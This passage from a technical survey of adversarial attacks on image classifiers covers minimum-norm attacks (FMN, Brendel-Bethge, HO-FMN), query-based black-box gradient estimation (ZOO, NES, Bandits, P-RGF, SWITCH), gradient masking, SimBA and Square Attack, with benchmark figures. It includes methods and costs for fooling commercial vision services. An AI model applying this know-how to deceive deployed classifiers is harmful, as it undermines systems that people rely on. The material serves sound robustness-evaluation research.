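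With +5‖δ‖₂² instead, the margin flattens out and the true distance is 0.276. The first estimate is too small, so FMN estimates again from each new point, getting 0.267 and then 0.276. If the margin is almost flat around the original image, the estimate can be far larger than any possible change to the image, and the bound then has no effect.

### Projection, decay and the starting point

The projection differs for each norm. The table applies it to the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0.1).

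| Norm | Operation | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | keep the ε largest entries, set the rest to zero | 1 | (0, −0.4, 0) |
| ℓ1 | subtract the same amount from every entry's size, stopping at zero | 0.5 | (0.2, −0.3, 0) |
| ℓ2 | shrink the whole perturbation | 0.255 | (0.15, −0.2, 0.05) |
| ℓ∞ | cap every entry at ε | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) |

DDN keeps γ constant, so its bound goes on swinging by 5% to the end of the run. FMN lowers γ along half a cosine wave:

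γₖ = γ_K + ½ (γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

Here k is the current step and K the total. With γ₀ = 0.05 and γ_K = 0.0001 in a run of 1,000 steps, the bound moves by 2.5% per step halfway through, by 0.13% at step 900 and by 0.01% at the end. The disadvantage is that the bound can shrink only about 12-fold over 100 steps, compared with about 170-fold for constant cuts of 5%, so a good first estimate matters more. The step size α follows the same curve down to 0.00001.

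FMN can also start from an image that the model already puts in another class. It first uses ten queries for a binary search between that image and the original to find a misclassified point close to the boundary, then refines that point in the remaining steps.

### The Brendel-Bethge attack

FMN's main competitor always starts from an input that is already adversarial. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced it by adding gradients to an earlier label-only attack that follows the decision boundary. The gradients are used to choose each step. Other researchers call it the Brendel-Bethge attack, after the paper's first and last authors.

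The attack starts from the image closest to the original that the model assigns to another class. A binary search of up to ten steps along the line between the two images then brings it near the decision boundary. Each later step solves a small optimisation problem to find the move that ends closest to the original in the chosen norm. The move must be no longer than a set radius, keep the pixels valid and end where the linearised margin is zero. The radius, called the trust region, is the attack's only setting.

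Suppose the attack on the two-input model starts at δ = (−0.4, 0), where the margin is −0.2. The halvings bring it to about (−0.333, 0). The boundary point nearest the clean input, (−0.12, −0.16), is 0.267 away along the boundary. With a trust region of 0.1, the attack reaches that point in three steps, and the size of the perturbation falls from 0.333 to 0.260, 0.211 and then 0.2.

Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary, whereas an attack such as Carlini-Wagner must cross regions where a defence may have masked them. They tested six networks, five of them defended, and tried a wide range of settings for every attack. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the median ℓ2 perturbation was 1.15 for their attack, 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini-Wagner. The ℓ2 version of their attack came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries,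 while Carlini-Wagner often needed several hundred.

The attack also tolerated poor tuning. Changing the trust region by a factor of 100 in either direction worsened the result by less than 15%, while mistuning Carlini-Wagner by a factor of 10 worsened its result by almost 50%. Repeated runs mattered more. With one setting and one run per image, instead of eight settings and five runs, the attack did 15% to 19% worse.

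### FMN against the other attacks

Pintor and colleagues, who included Brendel, compared FMN with the Brendel-Bethge attack, DDN, Carlini-Wagner and FAB, an attack that also linearises the boundary. They tested the attacks on seven networks, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The four MNIST networks were an undefended one, Mądry and colleagues' network, Rony and colleagues' DDN-trained network, and one that Zhang and colleagues had trained for provable robustness. The three CIFAR-10 networks came from Mądry and colleagues, Rony and colleagues, and Carmon and colleagues, who had trained theirs with extra unlabelled images.

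Pintor and colleagues tuned every attack in two ways. To tune per image, they ran an attack 10 to 16 times on each image with different settings or starting points and kept the smallest perturbation. To tune per dataset, they chose the one configuration that worked best overall. Each run had at least 1,000 forward passes, so per-image tuning takes a lot of compute. FMN's grid had two values of γ₀, three step sizes and two starting points, which makes 12 runs and about 12,000 forward passes for each image.

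The table gives median perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks on two of the networks.

| Network | Norm | Brendel-Bethge, tuned per image | FMN, tuned per image | Brendel-Bethge, tuned per dataset | FMN, tuned per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | ℓ0 | 8 | 9 | 152 | 33 |
| Mądry, MNIST | ℓ1 | 5.81 | 2.95 | 49.83 | 4.18 |
| Mądry, MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.82 | 1.42 |
| Mądry, MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.330 | 0.339 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
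| Rony, CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 13 | 14 | 32 | 16 |
| Rony, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 8.62 | 8.26 | 17.13 | 9.52 |
| Rony, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Rony, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

When tuned per image, FMN and the Brendel-Bethge attack performed similarly, except under ℓ1 on the MNIST network. With a single configuration for all images, the Brendel-Bethge attack did much worse under the sparse norms. FMN also did worse, but by less.

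The starting point may explain part of the gap. Pintor and colleagues started the Brendel-Bethge attack from a randomly chosen image of another class, while its designers started from the nearest one. The designers also used more runs per image, and their median of 1.15 on the MNIST network is smaller than FMN's 1.23.

FMN had little advantage over DDN under ℓ2. In untargeted attacks with per-dataset tuning, each found the smaller median perturbation on three of the seven networks, and they tied on Rony and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

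Pintor and colleagues measured convergence as the number of queries an attack needed to get within 10% of its own final median. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under ℓ1, FMN took 48 queries, FAB 124 and Brendel-Bethge 674. Under ℓ2, DDN took 13 queries and FMN 28. Across all seven networks and four norms, in targeted and untargeted attacks, FMN needed 100 queries or fewer in 43 of 56 cases. Ten of the 13 exceptions were on the MNIST networks of Mądry and of Zhang and colleagues, where FMN took up to 631 queries.

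The time per query also varies. Brendel and colleagues reported that the extra optimisation problem hardly slowed their attack. Pintor and colleagues' timings agree for untargeted ℓ2 attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, where the Brendel-Bethge attack took 26.6 milliseconds per query and FMN took 24.9. Under ℓ∞, however, the Brendel-Bethge attack took 61.3 milliseconds and FMN 24.8. The gap widened to 60.9 against 5.1 milliseconds in targeted ℓ0 attacks on MNIST.

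### Comparison with PGD on ImageNet

The last test compared FMN with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet networks, ResNet18 and VGG16. Each attack had 1,000 queries per image on 1,000 images, and Pintor and colleagues tuned the attacks' step sizes on 20 other images. FMN started from the original image only.

| Norm and bound | PGD, ResNet18 | FMN, ResNet18 | PGD, VGG16 | FMN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
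| ℓ1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

The success rates are surprising at first because PGD aims directly at the tested bound and FMN does not, but PGD's settings may have affected them. The smallest step size that Pintor and colleagues tried was 0.001, which is 2.5 times the ℓ∞ bound. If PGD took sign steps, as it normally does under ℓ∞, each step could move a pixel across its whole allowed range. The ℓ∞ bound is also only a tenth of one brightness level, so rounding to 256 levels would erase every perturbation within it.

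### Where FMN loses

FMN found slightly larger ℓ∞ perturbations than the Brendel-Bethge attack on two robust MNIST networks, even when FMN was tuned for each image. The median was 0.339 for FMN and 0.330 for Brendel-Bethge on Mądry and colleagues' network, and 0.404 and 0.402 on Zhang and colleagues' network. On the second network, DDN also found smaller ℓ2 perturbations than FMN, with a median of 0.79 against 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps on these networks.

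Flat regions around the original image can't be the whole explanation, because half of FMN's runs started from an adversarial image and FMN still did worse. Noisy gradients could affect those runs too. Pintor and colleagues suggest averaging the gradient over several randomly perturbed copies of the image, which would reduce the noise but take more passes per step. They left this to later work, along with momentum and restarts.

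### HO-FMN: searching for the best configuration

FMN requires a choice of loss, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) and step-size schedule. In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) varied all three for ℓ∞ attacks on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and tuned the numerical settings of each combination on 100 images. At a bound of 8/255, mean robust accuracy was 64% to 68% for combinations that used the margin loss and 83% to 96% for those that used cross-entropy. Testing only with the worst combination would have overestimated the networks' robustness by about 30 percentage points. With the margin loss, the choice of optimiser and schedule changed the result by only four points.

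*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025), the fuller version, first appeared in 2024. It rewrites the attack so that its parts are interchangeable. It starts the bound ε at infinity instead of estimating it first, because the estimate would need an extra backward pass whenever the loss is not the margin. In preliminary tests, the estimate had saved queries early in the run without substantially changing the final result. HO-FMN also replaces the ℓ2-normalised gradient with its sign, as PGD does under ℓ∞. Pintor and colleagues had needed step lengths of 10 to 1,000 under ℓ∞, because a normalised gradient changes each pixel only slightly.

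For each network, the procedure is as follows:

1. List the configurations. Three losses, combined with plain gradient descent under two schedules or with the optimisers Adam and AdaMax, which adapt their own steps, make 12.
2. Run FMN with eight roughly random settings of the first configuration, such as its step size and momentum, and record the median perturbation size each time.
3. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that predicts the median for untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
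4. Try the setting with the largest expected improvement, add the result to the model and repeat, for 24 more runs.
5. Do the same for the other configurations, rank all 12 by their best median and attack a separate set of images with the top three.

The third loss, besides the margin and cross-entropy, is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores. Attacks using DLR took 22 of the 27 top-three places on the nine CIFAR-10 networks. DLR with gradient descent and cosine decay, otherwise close to the original FMN, came first on six of them. Mura and colleagues attribute this to the division, which makes the loss independent of the scale of the scores and so makes the step size easier to tune. That can't be the full reason, since the sign step already discards the gradient's length. The division also changes the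 gradient's direction, which may matter more.

Cross-entropy did much better here than in the 2023 experiments. It took two of the top-three places, and on one network its median was within 0.4% of the best. Part of the earlier failure probably came from how the attack used the loss. The later version takes sign steps, and its best step sizes were mostly below 0.3, compared with between 1 and 10 in the earlier paper.

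### What tuning gains and costs

Mura and colleagues compared HO-FMN with the original FMN and with APGD, a form of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. They tested the nine CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, using 1,000 images not used for tuning. Mean robust accuracy was 65.5% under the top-ranked HO-FMN configuration and 68.1% under the original FMN. HO-FMN's robust accuracy was 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points lower than the original's on every CIFAR-10 network, and 1.9 to 2.6 points lower on three ImageNet networks at a bound of 4/255.

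The advantage over APGD is much smaller. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, but that count uses the best of three HO-FMN configurations, chosen by their results on the test images, and the better of two APGD versions. The top-ranked configuration alone won on four networks, tied on one and lost on four. Its mean was 65.5%, against 65.7% for the better APGD version. On the ImageNet networks it won all three comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

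One FMN run of 200 steps on 128 images took 7.5 seconds. The search of 32 runs took 262.6 seconds, including about 23 for the statistical model. That search covered one configuration, so searching all 12 would take about 53 minutes per network at the same speed.

HO-FMN makes up some of the search time when the goal is a minimum-norm result. To get one from APGD, Mura and colleagues had to run it five times per batch, halving the range of possible bounds each time. On one network, HO-FMN with cross-entropy took 4.8 seconds for 128 images, and APGD with the same loss took 18.2. Their median perturbation norms were 0.053 and 0.054, a difference smaller than the 1/255 precision of the halving. The 4.8 seconds exclude the search. At 13.4 seconds saved per batch, HO-FMN makes up the time spent searching a single configuration after about 2,500 images, and all 12 after about 30,000, three times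 the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

Mura and colleagues tested only ℓ∞, and their search must be repeated for every new network. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues instead combined several minimum-norm attacks with default settings, dividing a fixed number of forward and backward passes among them. Their smallest combinations used 4,000 passes per image, of which FMN received 800 under ℓ∞, 300 under ℓ1, 200 under ℓ0 and none under ℓ2. They also built a minimum-norm version of APGD that takes its first bound from the dual norm and then raises and lowers it much as FMN does.

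## Estimating the gradient from the model's scores

DDN, FMN and the other attacks described so far need backward passes, which require the model's weights. An attacker who sees only the scores can run the same iterative attacks with an estimate of the gradient. To get one, the attacker changes the input slightly, runs the model again and divides the change in the output by the size of the change in the input. This ratio, called a finite difference, estimates the slope in only one direction, and an image has thousands of dimensions.

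In the formulas below, F(x) is any number that the attacker can compute from the scores, such as the margin or the loss.

### One pixel value at a time: ZOO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with estimated gradients. For pixel value i, the estimate is

ĝᵢ = ( F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is a small step, 0.0001 in their experiments. In the two-input model with h = 0.01, raising and lowering the first input by h gives margins of 1.03 and 0.97, so the slope is 0.06/0.02 = 3. Doing the same to the second input gives 1.04 and 0.96, so its slope is 4, and the gradient found with these four queries is (3, 4).

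Querying the model on both sides of x cancels the effect of curvature on the estimated slope. For example, if the margin is 1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ − 5‖δ‖₂², a one-sided difference with a step of 0.01 estimates the slope along δ₁ at x as 2.95, while a two-sided difference gives exactly 3.

Many services return probabilities instead of raw scores. ZOO therefore takes the logarithm of the true class's probability and subtracts the largest logarithm among the other classes. Each logarithm equals the class's raw score minus a constant shared by all classes, so the difference equals the margin between the raw scores.

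The network Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels, or 268,203 values. Estimating the full gradient once takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries. ZOO instead picks 128 values in each iteration, estimates their slopes and updates only those. On ImageNet, it also searches for a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image, which leaves 3,072 unknowns.

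ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, with perturbations 1% larger on MNIST and 11% larger on CIFAR-10 than those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. On Inception v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack. It ran for 1,500 iterations per image, which took 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes. A hard targeted attack, which aimed to have a bagel classified as a grand piano, first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or 3.9 million queries.

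### Random directions: NES

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixel values at once in random directions. The method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), an older family of optimisation techniques that work without gradients. The attacker draws n vectors u₁ to uₙ, whose entries are normally distributed random numbers, and computes

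ĝ = 1/(2nσ) · Σ ( F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ) · uᵢ

where σ is the size of the probing step. Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, and the estimate averages the directions, weighted by their slopes.

In the two-input model, the estimate depends heavily on which direction is drawn at random. A pair of queries along (0.6, 0.8) measures the full slope of 5 and contributes 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is the exact gradient. A pair along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the gradient, measures a slope of zero and contributes nothing. A pair along (1, 0) measures a slope of 3 and contributes (3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the gradient. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) If the measured slopes are accurate, no contribution can point against the gradient, because its dot product with the gradient is the slope squared,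 which is never negative.

The attack then takes ordinary PGD steps with the sign of the estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate and σ = 0.001. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of them and took a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate a single full gradient with ZOO's formula. At the price they quote for a commercial image classifier, $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, the median attack would cost about $22.

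Some services return only the top class and its score, so an attacker can't initially see the target class's score. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from an image of the target class and move it towards the original. They shrink the ℓ∞ bound around the original in small steps, from 0.5 to 0.05, and use NES to keep the target class on top. If the target class is no longer on top even with a very small step, they widen the bound again and then shrink it more slowly. This partial-information attack succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. They also used it to make Google's image-recognition service label a picture of skiers as a dog. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates a direction from even less information, because it uses only the predicted label.

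The NES formula uses two queries for each direction. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, used one-sided differences instead. All directions share one query at x, so Q directions take Q + 1 queries instead of 2Q. They found that 20 directions per estimate were enough in practice.

### Why a poor estimate is enough

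Fifty random directions reveal very little about a gradient with 268,203 entries. Take any set of D directions at right angles to one another in a space with D dimensions. The squared cosines between the gradient and these directions add up to 1, so they average 1/D. Random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles to one another, so q of them together capture about q/D of the gradient's squared length. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is then

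cos ≈ √(q/D) = √(50/268,203) ≈ 0.014

A theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) leads to a more exact formula for the cosine, √(q/(D + q − 1)), which gives the same result here. By this formula, reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 89,000 directions.

The attack still makes progress because the usual bounds are large. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 0.05 · √268,203, or about 26. If a perturbation of that length has a cosine of 0.014 with the gradient, its component along the gradient is about 0.35. That is close to the average ℓ2 length of 0.37 that the white-box attack in ZOO's experiments needed to fool the same network. Taking the sign of the estimate reduces the component by about a fifth, and networks are not linear over such distances, so one long step would not be reliable. Over many short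 steps, the errors tend to cancel because each new estimate errs in a different random direction, while the components along the gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps with 50 fresh directions each, the sum of the estimates would have a cosine of 0.14 with the gradient.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how rough a gradient estimate can be and still fool a network. They ran FGSM with ε = 0.05, using the gradient's true sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. The network misclassified more than 60% of the 1,000 ImageNet images. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct.

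### Tiling and carrying information between steps: Bandits

Ilyas and colleagues also proved that NES comes very close to the least-squares estimate, which is the best available to an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. Saving queries therefore requires some prior knowledge, and they found two sources of it.

One is the previous step. Along the path of an NES attack, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine of about 0.9, yet NES starts each estimate from nothing. Their attack, Bandits, keeps a running vector v and corrects it with two queries per step:

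v ← v + β · ( F(x + h(v + ζu)) − F(x + h(v − ζu)) ) / (hζ) · u

Here F is the loss, u is a random direction, and β, h and ζ are step sizes. If tilting v towards u raises the loss more than tilting it away, v moves towards u. The attack then moves the image one PGD step along v. This saves queries only if the gradient changes little from one step to the next.

The other source is the image itself. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can use one value for each tile of k × k pixels, which reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of k². In the two-input model, a tile covering both inputs leaves only the direction (0.707, 0.707). One pair of queries along it gives a slope of 4.95, and the resulting estimate has a cosine of 0.99 with the gradient (3, 4). Tiling fails when neighbouring slopes have opposite signs. If the gradient were (3, −4), the cosine would be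 only 0.14.

Ilyas and colleagues compared the attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images. They again used Inception v3, but without target classes, and allowed at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Norm | Failure rate | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries, images on which NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | ℓ∞ | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, running vector only | ℓ∞ | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
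| Bandits, running vector and tiles | ℓ∞ | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| NES | ℓ2 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Bandits, running vector only | ℓ2 | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Bandits, running vector and tiles | ℓ2 | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because an attack that also succeeds on hard images uses more queries on them. With both kinds of knowledge, Bandits used 2.5 times fewer queries than NES under ℓ∞ and 2.9 times fewer under ℓ2. Under ℓ2, most of the reduction came from the tiles.

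### Directions from a surrogate model

Attacks that rely only on a surrogate model are often too weak, especially with a target class. In ZOO's CIFAR-10 tests, Carlini-Wagner examples made on a surrogate fooled the target model in 5.3% of targeted attacks, while ZOO succeeded in 96.8%. The surrogate's gradient can still help choose search directions, and computing it takes no queries to the target model.

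Cheng and colleagues built this into random gradient-free estimation (RGF), a one-sided relative of NES. Let s be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1. Their method, P-RGF, replaces each random direction with

u = √λ · s + √(1 − λ) · w

where w is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to s, and λ sets how far the attack relies on the surrogate. The best λ depends on the cosine between s and the target's gradient, and the attacker can estimate this cosine. One extra query gives the target's slope along s. Ten more, in random directions, give the length of the target's gradient, because the average squared slope in a random direction is the squared length divided by D. The attack repeats the length estimate only every ten steps.

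For 50 directions on Inception v3, Cheng and colleagues' formula sets λ to 1 once the cosine exceeds about 0.019. The attack then follows the surrogate and uses no queries on random directions, because even a surrogate that only slightly resembles the target gives a better gradient estimate than 50 random directions.

They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images under an ℓ2 bound, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks. Success rates were all between 97.7% and 99.8%, so the means are comparable.

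| Target | RGF | P-RGF | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 43% |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 61% |

The reduction in queries was largest on ResNet-50, which has nearly the same design as the surrogate. Adding tiles reduced the queries on Inception v3 further, to 649. The surrogate helped most at the start of an attack, and its gradient matched the target's less and less as the attack changed the image.

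*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) drops the random directions. Its attack, SWITCH, steps along the surrogate's gradient and checks the loss with one query. If the loss has fallen, it tries the opposite step and keeps the better of the two. On a nearly linear model, one of the two steps must raise the loss, so even a surrogate whose gradient points the wrong way is useful.

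On a CIFAR-10 network under an ℓ2 bound of 1, SWITCH succeeded on 97.3% of images with a mean of 139 queries, while RGF succeeded on 99.4% with a mean of 1,622. Following the surrogate without switching succeeded on only 80.5%. SWITCH's mean ranged from 48 to 147 queries depending on the surrogate. In targeted attacks, SWITCH succeeded on 89.6% of images and RGF on 97.5%, but RGF used about four times as many queries. Ma and colleagues therefore added a version that falls back on 50 random directions when neither step raises the loss. On this network, it matched RGF's success rates in both untargeted and targeted attacks and used about 1,000 fewer queries per image in each.

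### Why the estimates fail under gradient masking

A finite difference estimates the same slope that a backward pass computes, so the estimate is usually useless where the slope is. In the two-input model with scores multiplied by 1,000, the probabilities come out as 1 and 0 all around x, so every difference is zero. An attacker who sees the raw scores can still estimate the slopes of the margin.

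Rounding inputs causes the same problem. Suppose the two-input model rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1. A probe of 0.01 around (0.5, 0.5) leaves the score unchanged, while a probe of 0.1 returns the correct slope of 3. An attacker can therefore often get past rounding with a larger probing step, but large steps give inaccurate estimates on curved models. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) raised NES's step from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, and its failure rate under ℓ∞ rose from 5.1% to 22.8%.

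Steps are usually very small. ZOO's step of 0.0001 is about 1/39 of one brightness level, so saving a probe with 256 levels would round it back to the original image. Cheng and colleagues, whose probes changed a typical pixel by about the same amount, tested them on defended models. Compressing the image as a JPEG first, which rounds away fine detail, cut RGF's success rate on Inception v3 from 97.7% to 41.5%. With tiles, the rate under JPEG compression was 70.4%, probably because JPEG preserves coarse patterns better.

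Randomness is harder to overcome, because the two queries of a pair no longer measure the same function. If the two-input model's margin varied by 0.1 from run to run, the slope estimated from a pair of probes at 0.01 would be off by about 7, more than the true slope of 5. Against a defence that randomises the input, RGF succeeded on 19.5% of images. P-RGF succeeded on 60.4%, because the surrogate gradient it uses doesn't contain this noise.

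Some networks may be difficult to attack this way even without a defence. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that NES performed unevenly across networks, and suggests that its gradient estimates are unstable when the network is not smooth.

Low success rates of this kind do not mean that the model is robust. Ma and colleagues attacked a network protected by JPEG compression on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. RGF succeeded on 3.2% of images and Bandits on 8.1%, but Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, succeeded on 97.9%, so adversarial examples existed for most of the images on which the estimators failed. Against another defence, ComDefend, Bandits did slightly better than Square Attack, succeeding on 39.6% of images compared with 36.1%. A tester who uses gradient-free attacks to look for masking therefore needs more than one kind.

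### Estimators inside a diffusion model

Newer attacks can swap one of these estimators for another. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies them while redrawing the image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The attack adds back the noise of the last five steps and then removes it. It runs an estimator on the noisy image before the first step and after each of the five steps, to push the result towards the most likely wrong class.

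Each of these six runs may use 60 or 120 queries, so an image takes at most 360 or 720. The table shows the mean accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers, which was 89.4% on the clean images.

| Estimator | 360 queries | 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| ZOsignSGD (NES with one-sided differences) | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |

ZOsignSGD probably leads at 360 queries because it tests nearly twice as many directions for the same number of queries. These query counts are not comparable with those of the earlier attacks because the perturbation has no bound in pixel space and the estimators work on the diffusion model's compressed version of the image, which has far fewer values than the image.

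Chen and colleagues also alter the text prompt that guides the diffusion model. Adding the most likely wrong class to the prompt takes one extra query per step, or 365 in total. This lowered accuracy under ZOsignSGD from 21.3% to 14.6%, but made the images look less natural. They also tried using ZOsignSGD a second time to find a small change to the original prompt, which took 665 queries in total and lowered accuracy to 15.4% with almost no loss of image quality. With ZOsignSGD, though, using extra queries for the image updates lowered accuracy further, to 12.1% with 720 queries and no change to the prompt.

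## Square Attack, which keeps random changes that help

Most methods in the previous section use queries to find a direction before moving the image. An attacker who sees the scores can also change the image at random, query the model, and keep the change only if the margin falls. Rastrigin introduced this optimisation method, called random search, in 1963. It differs from drawing random points from the ε-ball because every trial starts from the best image so far.

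### SimBA, a simple relative

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed an ℓ2 attack called SimBA. The attacker first fixes a step size s and a set of directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a direction q that the attack has not used yet.
2. Add s·q to the image and query the model. Keep the change if the probability of the true class has fallen.
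3. If it has not, subtract s·q instead, query again and apply the same test.
4. If neither change helps, drop q.

If one of the two signs always helped and the first guess were right half the time, an update would take 1.5 queries on average. Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5.

SimBA fails on the two-input model with margin 1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ when its directions are the two inputs and s = 0.1. Raising the first input increases the margin to 1.3, so SimBA lowers that input instead and gets 0.7. Raising the second input then gives 1.1, and lowering it gives 0.3. SimBA has now used both directions, and the model is still right. With s = 0.15, the same four queries bring the margin to −0.05, so the attack succeeds.

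Because the directions are at right angles to each other, T updates of size s give a perturbation of ℓ2 length s√T. Guo and colleagues used s = 0.2 on ImageNet, so the length reaches 5 after 625 updates, which take about 900 queries.

SimBA's directions can be single pixel values or wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. On ResNet-50, 98% of the low-frequency waves lowered the true class's probability when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single pixel values. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the pixel version succeeded on 98.6%, with means of 1,665 queries and an ℓ2 perturbation of 3.98. The low-frequency version succeeded on 97.8%, with means of 1,283 queries and a perturbation of 3.06. In untargeted tests on Google's image-recognition service, SimBA removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 pictures within 5,000 requests.

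### One trial of Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, point out two weaknesses of SimBA. Its updates are small, and a later update cannot undo an earlier one because the two are at right angles. Their attack instead uses almost the whole perturbation bound from the first query and can change the same pixels many times.

Under ℓ∞, it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, each of the three colour channels moves by +ε or −ε at random. The attack then repeats these operations:

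1. Size: take the side length h of the square from a fixed schedule.
2. Place: choose a random position at which the whole square fits in the image.
3. Colour: choose +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel, and set the perturbation to that value everywhere in the square.
4. Clip: reset invalid pixel values.
5. Test: query the model once. Keep the new image if the margin is lower than the best so far, and stop if the model misclassifies it.

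The published algorithm carries out step 3 by adding 2ε or −2ε and projecting back onto the ε-ball. When it adds 2ε, a perturbation of −ε becomes +ε, and one already at +ε rises to 3ε before the projection returns it to +ε.

Every trial is therefore at a corner of the ℓ∞ ε-ball. This ball is a cube, and at its corners every entry has changed by exactly ε, although clipping makes the change slightly smaller for pixels that are nearly black or white. FGSM also moves to a corner, which it chooses using the signs of the gradient, while Square Attack searches for a good corner without a gradient.

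With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.15, the two-input model has four corners:

| Perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|
| (+0.15, +0.15) | 2.05 |
| (−0.15, +0.15) | 1.15 |
| (+0.15, −0.15) | 0.85 |
| (−0.15, −0.15) | −0.05 |

Suppose a "square" is a single input and the random start is (+0.15, −0.15), which has a margin of 0.85. Setting the second input to +0.15 raises the margin to 2.05, so the attack rejects that trial. Setting the first input to −0.15 lowers the margin to −0.05, so the attack succeeds. The other two possible trials change nothing. One of the four possible trials succeeds, so the attack needs four queries on average after the start.

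The squares start large and shrink as the attack proceeds. Each square covers a fraction p of the image's pixels, and its side h is the whole number closest to √(p·w²) for an image w pixels wide. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues start at p = 0.05, so for an image 224 pixels wide, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

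### The ℓ2 version

The ℓ2 bound limits the length of the whole perturbation, so an attack that already uses the whole bound can enlarge the perturbation in one place only by shrinking it elsewhere. Each trial of the ℓ2 version picks two random square windows. It sets the perturbation in the second window to zero and moves the freed length to the first, where it also adds a new pattern. If the perturbation has length 3 in the first window and 4 in the second, the first can grow to √(9 + 16) = 5 without changing the total. The attack also reuses any length lost to clipping.

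The new pattern has two centres of opposite sign, and its values fade with distance from them. This imitates typical ℓ2 perturbations, which change a few places strongly and the rest slightly. The attack starts from a 5 × 5 grid of such patterns, scaled so that the whole grid has ℓ2 norm ε.

### Why squares, and why one colour

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. A change affects that sum most when it covers all of those pixels. An attacker who may change only k pixels should therefore arrange them so that as many filter positions as possible lie entirely inside the changed region.

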